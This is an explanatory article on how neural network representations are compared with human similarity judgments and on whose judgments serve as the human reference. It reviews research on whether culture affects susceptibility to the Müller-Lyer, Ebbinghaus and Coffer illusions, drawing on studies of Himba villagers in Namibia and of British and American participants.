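# Cultural and individual variation in perception and the choice of a human reference for AI models

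## What it means to align a model's representations with people

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems treat the same things as alike or different. The systems can be two people, a person and a monkey, or a person and a computer program. In research on artificial intelligence (AI), one is usually a neural network and the other is a group of people who have judged pictures or words. Researchers score networks by how well they match these judgments, and some now train networks to match them better.

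The human judgments that a model is scored against or trained to match come from particular people doing a particular task. Together, these judgments make up a human reference. People differ in such judgments between and within cultures, and they may sometimes differ in what they see. A model can therefore fit one human reference well and another badly, so calling it "human-aligned" doesn't specify whose representations it matches.

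### Vectors and judgments of likeness

A representation is the internal pattern by which a mind or a model encodes something. In a neural network, this pattern is a vector, a list of often hundreds of numbers. When an image network processes a photograph of a cat, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the output of a late layer serves as the network's representation of the photograph. Language models produce vectors for words in a similar way. A single number in a vector usually means little on its own, so researchers study where vectors lie relative to one another.

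Cosine similarity is a common measure of how similar two vectors are. One multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the toy vectors cat (3, 1), dog (2, 1) and candelabra (0, 2), the cosine similarity is 0.99 for cat and dog, but only 0.32 for cat and candelabra and 0.45 for dog and candelabra.

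Researchers can't read a person's representations directly, as they can a network's vectors. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) therefore infers them from behaviour, as psychologists have long done. People rate how similar many pairs of pictures are, and researchers compare a table of these ratings with a table of the network's similarities for the same pictures. The two can match even if nothing in the brain resembles a list of numbers, because only the patterns of similarity are compared.

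*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) is a survey by some thirty researchers from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. It divides most studies of representational alignment into five parts: the items that both systems receive, the systems themselves, the measurements taken from each, the representations inferred from those measurements, and a function that turns the two representations into one score. Researchers have some control over all five. According to the survey, the choice of items alone can change the score dramatically.

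### One odd-one-out trial

Much of the human data comes from the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three photographs and picks the one least like the other two, leaving the most similar pair. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) gave the task, using photographs without captions, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. This was an early round of what became the THINGS dataset. One advantage of the task is that people don't have to rate similarity with a number, so it doesn't matter if one person's "7 out of 10" is another person's 5.

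Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, give an easy trial and a hard one. With a cat, a dog and a candelabra, the candelabra is the odd one out. With a knife, a table and a candelabra, the answer is not obvious, because the knife and the table are both used for meals, the table and the candelabra both furnish a room, and the knife and the candelabra may both be metal. To find a network's answer, the researchers compute the cosine similarity for each pair of pictures and take the picture left out of the most similar pair as the odd one out. The network's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of trials on which its answer matches the human one.

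Since people do not all give the same answer, a model of their behaviour has to predict probabilities. Write s_ab for the similarity of items a and b. The usual choice rule is:

P(a and b are the chosen pair) = exp(s_ab) / (exp(s_ab) + exp(s_ac) + exp(s_bc))

Here exp(x) means the number 2.718 raised to the power x. It is always positive and grows quickly, so a modest lead in similarity becomes a larger lead in probability, and dividing by the sum makes the three probabilities add up to 1. With invented similarities, the hard trial could look like this:

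| Pair | Similarity s | exp(s) | Probability of being chosen | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table, candelabra | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.55 | knife |
| knife, table | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.33 | candelabra |
| knife, candelabra | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.12 | table |

If cat and dog have a similarity of 4 in the easy trial and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0, the rule gives cat and dog a probability of 0.96. Only the differences between the similarities matter, so adding 1 to all three doesn't change the probabilities.

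Zheng and colleagues used the rule to infer similarities from observed choices. They gave each object a vector of non-negative numbers and defined the similarity of two objects as the dot product of their vectors. An algorithm then adjusted the vectors to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushed small numbers towards zero. This left 49 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret. They did not fix the length of the vectors, because some pairs are so alike that people nearly always group them, and with unscaled cosine similarities, which cannot exceed 1, the rule could never give a probability above about 0.79.

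The rule does not distinguish variation within each person's answers from differences between people. A probability of 0.55 for the table and the candelabra is equally consistent with a population in which every person wavers and chooses that pair a little more than half the time, and one in which 55 per cent always choose it and the rest never do. Zheng and colleagues pooled answers across many people and acknowledge that they do not separate the two cases.

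### The noise ceiling

If people disagree, no model can agree with all of them. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given how inconsistent the human answers are. For the odd-one-out task, researchers show the same triplet to many people, take the share who gave the most common answer, and average these shares over many triplets. If 24 of 25 people choose the same object in one triplet and 13 of 25 do in another, the shares are 96 and 52 per cent, and the ceiling is their average, 74 per cent.

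Zheng and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets, kept the 614 triplets that still had at least 20 answers after quality checks, and estimated a ceiling of 67.3 per cent. Their own model reached 63.7 per cent. Random guessing scores 33.3 per cent, so the usable range is only 34 points, and a score in the low sixties is near the top of it. Other papers on the original data put the ceiling between 67.2 and 68.9 per cent. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, add that the method slightly overestimates the ceiling, because it always counts the most common answer in the sample, even if that answer was most common by chance. A study of faces, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), deals with a similar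 problem by reporting an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound comes from predicting each person's ranking from the average ranking of everyone, and the lower bound comes from doing the same with that person left out of the average.

Some of the inconsistency that the between-person ceiling counts as noise is surely carelessness, but a good part of it looks like steady disagreement. Hebart and colleagues also gave the same triplets twice to the same people, and the ceiling rose to about 86 per cent, compared with roughly 68 between people. The researchers treat the 86 per cent as an upper bound, because the repeats came after only 16 to 20 other triplets and people may have remembered some answers. A model exactly at the between-person ceiling would match the majority answer on every triplet and differ from about a third of the individual answers.

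### Why engineers want it, and from whom

Networks that are better at recognising images do not seem to have more human-like representations. Across the networks that Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues tested in 2022, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, had almost no correlation with odd-one-out accuracy (r = 0.099). Engineers who want human-like representations therefore have to aim for them deliberately, and the survey of the field lists some benefits: networks adjusted towards human judgments got better at learning a new category from a few examples, spotting anomalies and retrieving similar images. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context sensitivity improves human-machine visual alignment*, point to another use, in which models serve as "autoraters" that replace costly human judges, so it matters directly which judges they replace. Some researchers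 also hope that human-like representations will help with the harder task of giving AI systems acceptable values, though according to the survey, matching representations neither guarantees matching behaviour nor is necessary for it.

The same survey's formal description of these studies refers to "a representative human participant", although the answers come from many different participants. This is a reasonable simplification in a formula, and Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues do ask, in a short passage on risks, which humans one wishes to align towards. But the simplification hides at least four choices: who answers, which items they see, what they are asked, and how their answers are merged.

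How much it matters who answers depends on the subject. The survey describes an experiment on rhythm with 39 groups in 15 countries. Participants tapped back a short rhythm over several rounds, with each version they tapped becoming the next one to copy. Every group drifted towards rhythms with simple whole-number ratios, but how strongly they favoured particular rhythms varied substantially from place to place. The survey also describes a comparison of 1,010 word meanings in 41 languages, which found close agreement for number and kinship but much less for natural kinds and common actions.

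Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued in *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010) that psychologists drew most of their samples from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies and then wrote about people in general. They reviewed comparisons across populations, including work on visual perception and categorization, and concluded that WEIRD participants were often unusual and therefore a poor basis for claims about all humans. That the samples were narrow and that WEIRD participants differ from other people are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. A narrow sample does little harm where people everywhere answer alike, but researchers can only learn whether they do by testing people outside it.

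The choice of items matters because how similar two things seem depends on what they are compared with. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a tomato, which people might pair with milk when the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when the third object is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, participants judged chrome similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but dissimilar when it was tin. Researchers try to average out this effect. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people pair them across many different third images. This measure depends less on any one comparison but still depends on the whole set of images, so a set with many animals would give different similarities from a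 set full of tools.

What people are asked can reverse an answer. Kim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, had separate groups judge the same 190 objects by appearance, by concept and use, or by where one would find them. One demonstration trial showed a parrot, a chick and a tractor. For the group judging by place, the correct pair was chick and tractor, which both belong on a farm, and the instructions warned against pairing the two birds. The original THINGS task gave no such guidance and left people to decide what "similar" meant, so whatever they habitually took it to mean went into the data. (The judges in this study, incidentally, were 695 undergraduates at the University of Sydney who took part for course credit, and the researchers recorded nothing about their backgrounds except that they were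 over 18.)

The next step is to merge the answers. The default is a pooled reference, which combines all the answers without regard to who gave them. Suppose that 80 people from one group and 20 from another see the parrot, the chick and the tractor. Nine in ten of the larger group pair the birds, while nine in ten of the smaller group pair the chick with the tractor. In the pooled reference, 74 of the 100 answers pair the birds. A model that always pairs the birds therefore scores 74 per cent, which is the noise ceiling for this triplet. The score doesn't show that the model agrees with 90 per cent of the larger group but only 10 per cent of the smaller one.

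The alternative to pooling people's answers is to estimate individual weights, which measure how much each person relies on each of the dimensions a population shares. Psychologists have had methods for this since the 1970s, but these methods require many answers per person. Each participant in the Sydney study answered 170 or 250 triplets, while 190 objects can form 1,125,180. Researchers pool answers partly because they have too few from each person.

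### Seeing, attending and preferring

Two people who give different answers may differ in any of three ways, and a single odd-one-out choice is not enough to determine which. They may see different things, as when one line looks longer than another to one person but the two lines look equal to the other person. They may see the same things but attend to different properties, one going by colour and the other by shape. Or they may both notice everything relevant but prefer different groupings, one putting the chick with the parrot and the other putting it with the tractor.

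Further testing can help separate differences in perception, attention and preference. A difference in what people see should persist when they are told to ignore it, as when a line still looks longer after a ruler has shown that it isn't. Differences in attention should shrink once the experimenter directs everyone to the same property. People with only a preference can give the other grouping on request and may well find it sensible. Most of the Sydney students managed to judge by the property assigned to them. Kim and colleagues kept 628 of the 695 after dropping those who failed more than three of five check questions, though that is a lenient threshold.

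Kim and colleagues also compared the judgments with electrical brain recordings from other people, who had only looked at pictures of the same objects. For judges who had worked from pictures, judgments of appearance began to match the recordings independently of the other judgments about 108 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and judgments of concept and use did so at 160 to 184 milliseconds. Judgments of place had almost no independent match, apart from a modest late signal in one of the two sets of recordings. The same recordings therefore matched more than one way of judging, which is some reason to doubt that people who group things differently must see them differently, although the study compared instructions, not cultures.

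Attention has a long history in theories of similarity. According to Born and colleagues, Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity could not be distance in a space, because it changes with context and can be asymmetric, so that a resembles b more than b resembles a. Robert Nosofsky answered in 1986 that distances work very well if the dimensions can be stretched or shrunk to suit the context. Born and colleagues illustrate the effect of context with three pictures, which show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. When a picture of a deer appears alongside them, people remove the canoe, because the deer draws attention to the animals. A network without access to the deer removed the dog and kept the two vehicles.

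The distinction between perception and habit matters for alignment because most networks store each picture as one fixed point. If the people who provide the human reference usually attend to shape, or prefer to group things by kind, training on their answers moves the vectors for things of the same shape or kind closer together, just as it would if those things looked more alike to them. The model's geometry then includes a habit that a person could drop when asked.

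## The Müller-Lyer illusion and the dispute over whether culture changes it

Psychologists have long cited the Müller-Lyer illusion as evidence that people raised in different cultures can see the same thing differently, not just attend to or prefer different things. The figure, which the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer described in 1889, has two lines of equal length with a pair of short fins at each end. The fins on one line fold back, as on a double-headed arrow, while those on the other spread outward like the fork of a Y. The forked line looks longer even after the viewer has measured both.

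In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that vision works largely independently of what a person believes, because the illusion persists even in people who know the lines are equal. If growing up in a particular place could weaken or remove the illusion, culture would be changing how the lines look when a person's own knowledge can't.

### Measuring the illusion

To measure illusion susceptibility, researchers lengthen the arrow line until a person can no longer tell which line is longer. The length difference at that point is called the point of subjective equality. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025), a critical review of work on the illusion, reports a 1992 experiment in which the arrow line had to be 1.28 times as long as the forked line for the two to look equal.

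Some researchers let people find this point themselves. The anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who tested Murray Islanders in the Torres Strait around 1900, had them slide one part of a box-like device until the two lines looked equal. Others show a series of drawings and ask which line is longer. If the arrow line is longer by 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent in seven drawings, someone who picks the forked line in the first four and the arrow line in the last three has a point of subjective equality between 15 and 20 per cent. But someone who misunderstood the question and answered at random would also pick the forked line about half the time, so the number of forked-line choices alone can't distinguish a moderate illusion from confusion. This matters a good deal when the instructions pass through an interpreter.

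### The study of 1963 and 1966

The study behind the cultural claim was published as an article in 1963 and as a book in 1966. *The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception* (Segall, Campbell and Herskovits, 1968), a reprint of the book's concluding chapter, reports that fieldworkers collected complete answers from 1,878 people over six years. The 16 samples varied widely in size. The largest was 344 Ankole people in Uganda, and the smallest were 46 San hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari, 44 white South Africans and 30 students at Northwestern University in Illinois. The others included Zulu, Fang, Ijaw and Bété people, the Hanunóo of the Philippines, labourers at a gold mine near Johannesburg, and 208 residents of Evanston, Illinois.

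People first took a short comprehension test with more obvious comparisons. Each person then saw 12 Müller-Lyer drawings, in which the difference in length varied, and chose the longer line in each. The lines were a different colour from the fins and did not touch them, so that people would know which parts to compare. A person's score was the number of answers consistent with the illusion.

The European and American samples scored significantly higher than the non-Western ones. The San, the Bété farmers of the Ivory Coast and the mine labourers scored lowest. Segall and colleagues placed most weight on a contrast with a second illusion, in which a vertical line looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length. On that illusion, the Western samples scored relatively low, and many of the non-Western samples scored significantly higher. A general factor, such as poor eyesight or lack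 of interest in the task, would not easily explain differences in opposite directions.

Later writers made the result sound more dramatic. In their 2010 paper on WEIRD samples, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan used the illusion as their leading example and wrote that the effect could not be detected in two populations. Popular Science's *Are These Lines The Same Height?* said that the San did not show the illusion at all and that the Suku and Bété showed little or none of it.

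### Corners in depth

The best-known explanation, the carpentered-world hypothesis, is based on how corners look. A person facing the inside corner of a room sees a vertical edge where two walls meet, with the lines of the ceiling and floor spreading away from its ends. Together they form the forked figure, and the edge is its farthest part. The outside corner of a house forms the arrow figure, in which the edge is the nearest part and the lines of the roof and ground run back from it.

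If two edges cover the same length on the retina, the farther one must be longer. An edge 4 metres away, for example, has to be a third longer than one 3 metres away. The psychologist Richard Gregory proposed in 1963 that the visual system also corrects for distance when we look at the drawing, even though the paper is flat. On his account, it treats the forked line as a distant edge and enlarges it.

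Segall and colleagues added an account of how people learn to read the fins as depth. In their account, people who live among rectangular rooms, houses and furniture see such corners constantly, so the habit becomes automatic. People with few corners around them have no reason to acquire it and should see the lines closer to their true lengths. The researchers thought that experience with pictures might have a similar effect, since it teaches people to read flat lines as solid objects. In both cases, the cause would be a person's surroundings. Cognition and Culture's blog post *Culture and Perception, part II* otherwise accepts the data but points out that this would be an indirect effect of culture and would not show whether beliefs or symbols alter vision.

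The hypothesis has a strong and a weak form. In 1963 the researchers wrote that carpentered surroundings "could enhance, or even produce" the illusion. The strong form, that surroundings produce the illusion, predicts that some healthy adults do not experience it at all. The weak form, that surroundings only enhance it, predicts that everyone experiences it, but more strongly in some populations than in others. Much of the present dispute depends on which form is meant. Amir and Firestone argue mainly against the strong form, which they call the Cultural Byproduct Hypothesis. It holds that the illusion arises from visual experience during a person's life and that the people who have it are the exception in human history.

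### Animals, landscapes, dots and touch

Many animals experience the illusion. In one experiment that Amir and Firestone describe, guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the researchers then showed them Müller-Lyer lines of equal length, the fish went to the forked one, and control tests ruled out a preference for the fins or for the figure that took up more space. Other studies found the effect in pigeons, parakeets, horses, capuchin monkeys and bearded dragons. Some of these animals may have learned it from human buildings (the horses lived in a barn), but this is a poor explanation for the guppies, which grew up in a tank with gravel and plants. From inside the tank they could only have seen inner corners, yet they misjudged the length of lines with either kind of fin when the other line had none. Pet dogs in Britain, which live among as much carpentry as their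 owners, did not show the illusion in the one study reviewed.

This evidence makes it hard to believe that culture creates the illusion. But we can't learn from a fish's choice between two lines whether the illusion is as strong for people in a Kalahari camp as for people in Evanston. Amir and Firestone themselves think several mechanisms probably produce it. If so, people could share an old bias with guppies and also have a learned one.

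The argument from landscapes bears more directly on the size of any difference. Howe and Purves (2005) scanned outdoor scenes of grass, trees and slopes with a laser, which gave them the distance of every point in each image. They then found patterns that matched the Müller-Lyer figure and calculated the physical length of the source of each matching line. Lines that matched the forked figure tended to have longer sources. Scenes with buildings showed the same bias, but no more strongly. If people learn the illusion from their surroundings, they could learn it from hills and vegetation as well as from walls, and we would expect it to be about as strong in country people as in city people. This assumes that the images are a fair sample of what people spend their time looking at. Amir and Firestone claim only that people who live without carpentry would still have the necessary information,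 not that the illusion comes from scene statistics.

Soon after discovering the illusion, Müller-Lyer found that curves could replace the straight fins. Other versions have no lines at all. The illusion also works with nine dots in three groups, and with faces, where the gap between two noses looks different depending on whether the people face towards or away from each other. These versions are a serious problem for the idea that carpentry causes the illusion, and for the alternative that perspective drawing does, since neither has an obvious connection with dots or noses. They are weak evidence against cultural differences in general, and Amir and Firestone say that this argument is less general than the others. They challenge their opponents to predict that people in non-Western societies won't see the face version, but they don't present a finding on whether those people see it.

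The illusion also works by touch. In the 1992 experiment, blindfolded people ran a finger along raised ridges on braille paper. The arrow ridge had to be 1.3 times as long as the forked one to feel equal, nearly the same ratio as in vision. A later study found that people who were more susceptible by eye were also more susceptible by hand, so part of the variation between individuals seems to be consistent across the two senses. Gregory's account doesn't explain the touch illusion, because it depends on the eye turning solid corners into flat arrow and fork shapes, and a finger touches the corner itself. Populations could still differ in a bias that sight and touch share, which the touch experiments didn't test.

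### Children who had just gained sight

Gandhi and colleagues (2015) tested nine children in north India, aged 8 to 16, who had been blind from dense cataracts in both eyes. The tests followed surgery on one eye and 48 hours under a patch. Every child judged the forked line to be longer in every version of the figure. Gregory had reported the opposite in the 1960s for a man who gained his sight after about fifty years of blindness, but that was only one patient, tested in middle age.

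Joseph Henrich and co-authors objected in 2022 that the sample was tiny, that the measure was crude, and that nobody had established how much the children had seen earlier in life. Amir and Firestone answer that a result of nine out of nine would happen by chance only once in 512 times, which is enough if the question is whether the illusion is there. On earlier sight, they cite parents' reports of noticing the blindness within months of birth, and eye examinations that supported those reports. They also cite studies in which people blind from birth, including several who could not tell light from dark, felt the touch version of the illusion at least as strongly as sighted people did.

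This reply seems right about the strong claim. If a child with almost no visual history has the illusion, years among carpentered corners can't be necessary for it. The complaint about the measure has some force on the weaker claim, because a choice between two lines shows the direction of an error but not its size. The children could have given the same answers with an illusion of 5 per cent or 25 per cent. The illusion is also generally stronger in children than in adults, which counts against the idea that people build it up through experience. Segall and colleagues admitted that their age trends did not support their hypotheses, but replied that a real test needed younger children than anyone had yet studied.

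### Problems with the old field data

None of this explains why the field researchers found differences. Amir and Firestone answer that other studies found different patterns and that the 1966 study had faults.

Rivers found a weaker illusion in Murray Islanders than in English people, as the carpentry account would predict. But with an improved device he found the strongest illusion of all among the Urali and Sholaga, forest peoples of southern India, and a weaker one among the pastoral Toda than among the English. Amir and Firestone reanalysed his published figures with modern statistics and found that only 5 of 15 comparisons between groups were significant, and most of those 5 compared people tested with different versions of the device. A 1970 South African study found that rural Xhosa people were more susceptible than urban Xhosa people and did not differ from white South Africans.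 Other researchers found the pattern the hypothesis predicts, for instance among the Inuit of Baffin Island and the Temne of Sierra Leone, so the evidence is mixed.

The housing in the 1966 study doesn't match the susceptibility scores either. Only the Zulu and the San lived mainly in round or curved dwellings, and the Zulu scored slightly above average. The Ijaw of the Niger Delta had nearly perfectly rectangular houses but scored below average, and the Bété, who scored near the bottom, had rectangular houses with rectangular doors and windows. The researchers had only what they called crude estimates of how carpentered each place was, because they relied on a questionnaire about the surroundings that one administrator filled in at each site.

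These conflicts are strong evidence against carpentry as the cause. They are weaker evidence that populations don't differ, because if the Urali and Sholaga really differ from the Toda, that is a difference between populations, though not one the carpentry hypothesis predicts. Anyone who dismisses the differences altogether has to doubt the measurements.

There are reasons to doubt these results. Many fieldworkers relied on interpreters and could not be sure what the respondents had been told. One administrator admitted to an impulse to correct people whose answers he didn't expect. The researchers also left out people with suspicious patterns of answers, who made up more than half of some samples. One such pattern was choosing the forked line every time, which may be a sign of carelessness, but a person who experienced the illusion very strongly would answer the same way. When everyone was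 included, the Zulu score moved closer to the Western ones.

Segall and colleagues, however, repeated the analysis with all 1,878 people and described the results as "substantially identical". The exclusions therefore probably did not create the overall gap between Western and non-Western samples, although they could have changed where a particular group stood. Poor translation is a more plausible cause of the gap because it would have affected almost only the non-Western samples. But it fits less well with many of those samples' higher scores on the horizontal-vertical illusion, which are perhaps the part of the old data that the critique explains least.

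### What defenders of a cultural effect still hold

Defenders' best reply is to give up the strong claim and keep the weak one. Henrich and his co-authors argued in 2022, before the critique appeared, that people have evolved abilities which develop reliably and also adapt, over a lifetime, to the environments that cultures create. On this view, an illusion can have ancient roots and still vary in strength. They read the landscape study as support because it connects illusions to the statistics of what people see. Amir and Firestone respond that evolution could have built those statistics into vision long ago, and the study does not show which reading is right. Henrich and his co-authors also wrote that the evidence for variation in strength remained "largely unchallenged". The critique has since challenged that evidence, but without new measurements showing that populations are alike. A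 team working in Namibia now cites its own results with visual illusions against the critique.

Two other comparisons narrow the possible causes a little. PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* describes an experiment in which researchers showed 22 illusions, including the Müller-Lyer, to participants matched in socioeconomic status. They found no evidence that literacy mattered, though their yes-or-no questions could miss a small effect. Michael Frank's team at Stanford University compared people in the United States and China and found no strong difference in the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which surrounding circles change the apparent size of a central one. The differences the team did find were mostly in tasks that involved verbal description or slow reasoning, according to Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision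 Has Fallen Apart*. Amir also expects culture to matter more for attention and memory than for the basic features of vision. But carpentry is common in both countries, so we can infer little from Frank's result about people who grow up without it.

### What this means for choosing a human reference

Someone choosing a human reference can be fairly confident about the direction of the Müller-Lyer illusion but much less confident about its strength. Judges from almost any population would probably do if a model only has to err in the same direction as people, but to match the size of the error, designers would need to measure the people the model is meant to represent. The 1966 scores can't replace those measurements, and it would be a mistake to use them to adjust American judgments towards a supposedly less susceptible norm.

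The direction of the error also can't show that a network sees like an American or like anyone else, although a network that errs in the same direction as people has something in common with human vision. Guppies are susceptible to the illusion, and so is a computer model of the brain's visual pathway that Amir and Firestone mention.

The way the old study handled odd answers is a warning for present datasets, because a check for careless workers can also remove people who understood the task but saw something different. The critique recommends translating instructions into the local language and back, using testers who don't know the hypothesis, and setting the exclusion rules in advance. People who build a human reference could do the same, and could also publish the scores with and without the excluded participants, as Segall and colleagues at least partly did.

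Narrow samples may still be a problem, even though this one example is weak. Amir and Firestone find the broader complaint about WEIRD samples generally compelling. Length judgments may well vary little between populations, but in an odd-one-out task people decide which items belong together, and learned habits can affect that decision far more than a judgment of which of two lines is longer.

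## Visual illusions tested in Namibian villages and in British and American samples

More recent evidence on whether culture changes vision comes largely from studies of the Himba, semi-nomadic cattle herders in northern Namibia. Traditional Himba villages consist mostly of round huts and contain few if any pictures, and villagers have very little contact with Western technology. Other Himba now live in Opuwo, the only permanent town within easy reach. Researchers can therefore compare villagers with people in Britain and the United States, and with Namibians who live among more pictures, print and rectangular buildings.

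### The Ebbinghaus illusion in adults

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones. *More Accurate Size Contrast Judgments in the Ebbinghaus Illusion* (De Fockert, Davidoff and colleagues, 2007) tested it on 8 Himba adults and 8 English adults. Each card showed two central circles, one surrounded by small shapes and one by large shapes, and people pointed to the central circle they thought was larger. The circle among small shapes was always 19 mm across, while the other varied between 17.66 and 22.15 mm.

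On average, the English participants saw the two circles as equal when the one among large shapes was 20.06 mm across, 5.6 per cent larger than the other. The Himba saw them as equal when it was 19.30 mm across, 1.6 per cent larger. Whether a person was Himba or English accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation between participants in how often they chose the circle among large shapes (partial eta squared = 0.414). This estimate is rough because each group had only eight people.

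The experiment also tested an explanation based on language, which the results did not support. The Himba have no words for geometric shapes, and the illusion is normally weaker when the surrounding shapes differ from the central one. If people without words for "circle" and "diamond" see the two as more alike, replacing the surrounding circles with diamonds should weaken the illusion less for them. Diamonds weakened the illusion in both groups, and the reduction did not differ significantly between the groups. De Fockert and colleagues suggest instead that the Himba pay more attention to local detail, perhaps because they need to recognise individual cattle by their markings.

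Misunderstood instructions are a poor explanation here, though they are a serious worry in the old Müller-Lyer data. When the two circles differed in size, the Himba chose the larger one 96 per cent of the time and the English 83 per cent, and people who misunderstand a task don't usually do better at it than those who understand it. The researchers could not completely rule out that the Himba were judging something else, such as the distance between the two circles, but they point out that this too would show attention to local detail.

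### Children in the villages, in Opuwo and in Britain

In *The ontogeny of visual context effects*, Bremner, Doherty and colleagues (2015) studied when the difference appears. Participants saw two orange circles on a computer screen and pointed to the one that looked bigger. In 20 trials the orange circles stood alone. In another 20, large grey circles surrounded the bigger orange circle and small grey circles surrounded the smaller one, so the illusion made the wrong answer more likely. The illusion score is the percentage of correct answers without grey circles minus the percentage with them.

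The main analysis covered 126 Himba villagers, 137 people from Opuwo and 120 from Britain. These are the average scores in the manuscript as it stood before peer review, so the published figures may differ:

| Age | Himba villages | Opuwo | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 5.3 | 10.3 | 1.6 |
| 7–8 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| 9–10 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 30.7 |
| 11–12 | 17.5 | 21.4 | 46.7 |
| 13–14 | 11.2 | 23.8 | 43.5 |
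| 15–17 | 12.0 | 19.7 | 46.5 |
| Adults | 10.7 | 19.3 | 47.5 |

British children showed a significant illusion from the age of 7 to 8, while village children first showed one at 11 to 12. The difference between the two groups became significant at 9 to 10, with an effect size d of 1.28, and d reached 2.30 in adults. Effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

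Young villagers probably had a weak illusion, even though it was not significant in any of the three youngest village groups. Each group had only 13 to 19 children, too few to detect a weak effect, but all three scored a little above zero. Combining their reported averages and spreads gives a mean score of 6.3 for 47 children, which would be unusual if there were no illusion at all (t is about 2.6).

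The young village children were also worse at the task when there were no grey circles. The reported averages imply that, up to the age of 10, they chose the larger circle about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the British children. A child who sometimes guesses will guess both with and without the grey circles, which lowers the illusion score regardless of what the child sees.

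This problem does not arise in the older groups. From age 11 upwards, the villagers were right 92.1 per cent of the time without grey circles and the British 93.4 per cent. With misleading grey circles, the villagers were right 79.6 per cent of the time and the British only 47.1 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. So the evidence for a difference in adults and teenagers is much stronger than the evidence that young village children lack the illusion.

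Bremner and colleagues also tried to separate perception from attention. In other tests, Himba villagers are better than British people at ignoring distractions, which might help them ignore the grey circles. This ability keeps improving into adulthood, so if it caused the gap between the groups, the gap should keep widening through the teenage years. The researchers found no significant widening after age 9 to 10 and concluded that the groups had acquired different perceptual biases by then.

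In their table, however, the gap between the British and village averages grows with each older age group, from 24 points at ages 9 to 10 to 37 points in adults. That growth may be chance, but with only 10 to 18 people in each teenage group, the experiment can't rule out attention as part of the cause.

### What the town sample adds

Across all ages, the average score was 10.2 in the villages, 17.6 in Opuwo and 34.0 in Britain, and all three differed significantly from one another. The 27 Himba in the town sample averaged 21.5, not significantly different from the 16.6 of townspeople from other ethnic groups. Being Himba, as opposed to living in a Himba village, is therefore unlikely to explain the weak illusion.

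Yet town life doesn't explain most of the gap with Britain. The average score for adults in Opuwo was only about a quarter of the way from the village average to the British one. Bremner and colleagues suggest this is because Opuwo is less urban than a British city, or because many of its older residents moved there too late in childhood for it to have much effect. The number of years a person had lived in a town had almost no correlation with their score (r = 0.06). An earlier experiment with all-black drawings found that town-dwelling Himba were about as susceptible as British adults, so the size of the gap between the town and Britain also seems to depend on the drawing.

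The researchers tentatively favour exposure to pictures and print, rather than a cluttered environment, as the cause of the gap, which appeared in early to middle childhood. They argue that clutter would affect a child from the start, while pictures and print become especially relevant at that age. Goldsmiths' announcement of the published study, *Urban living and access to schooling shapes how kids perceive size*, also cites schooling as a factor.

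However, the literacy experiment described earlier found no effect of reading, and Huettig, one of its researchers, told PsyPost that the result raised questions about other reports of cultural effects on illusions. Pictures could still matter even if reading doesn't. Differences in social structure seem a less likely cause, because a well-known theory predicts that people in interdependent societies, such as the Himba, pay more attention to context.

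### The Coffer figure

In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared how people in the United Kingdom and United States, a developing Namibian town and rural Namibian villages see visual illusions. The team, which cites its Namibian results against Amir and Firestone's critique, says this work more than doubles the number of illusions researchers have used to compare urban and rural people.

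The most striking result in the preprint *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* concerns the Coffer figure, a black-and-white pattern that looks either like rows of sunken rectangular panels or like circles set between them. Both shapes are in the drawing, so neither answer is a mistake. In the US and UK samples, 97 per cent of participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96 per cent of Himba from traditional villages saw only circles or saw them first.

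After the first answer, the researchers asked whether people could see any other shapes. blue News' *What you see reveals where you come from* (2025) gives the full breakdown, apart from the town's share for "only rectangles", which is what remains after the other three:

| Answer | US and UK | Namibian town | Himba villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only rectangles | 81% | about 1% | under 2% |
| Rectangles first, then circles | about 17% | 13% | under 3% |
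| Circles first, then rectangles | 3% | 67% | 48% |
| Only circles | 0% | 19% | 48% |

The headline figures of 97 and 96 per cent combine people who saw only one shape with people who saw both. In this illusion, the villagers were more likely to report the shape the other group usually saw. About half of them eventually reported rectangles, while only about a fifth of the British and American participants ever reported circles.

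The town falls between the villages and the US and UK on some measures but not others. Around 14 per cent of its participants saw rectangles first or saw only rectangles, which is much closer to the villages than to the US and UK. But about 80 per cent reported both shapes, more than in either of the other samples. We would not expect so many people to see both if living among rectangular buildings simply replaced one way of seeing with another.

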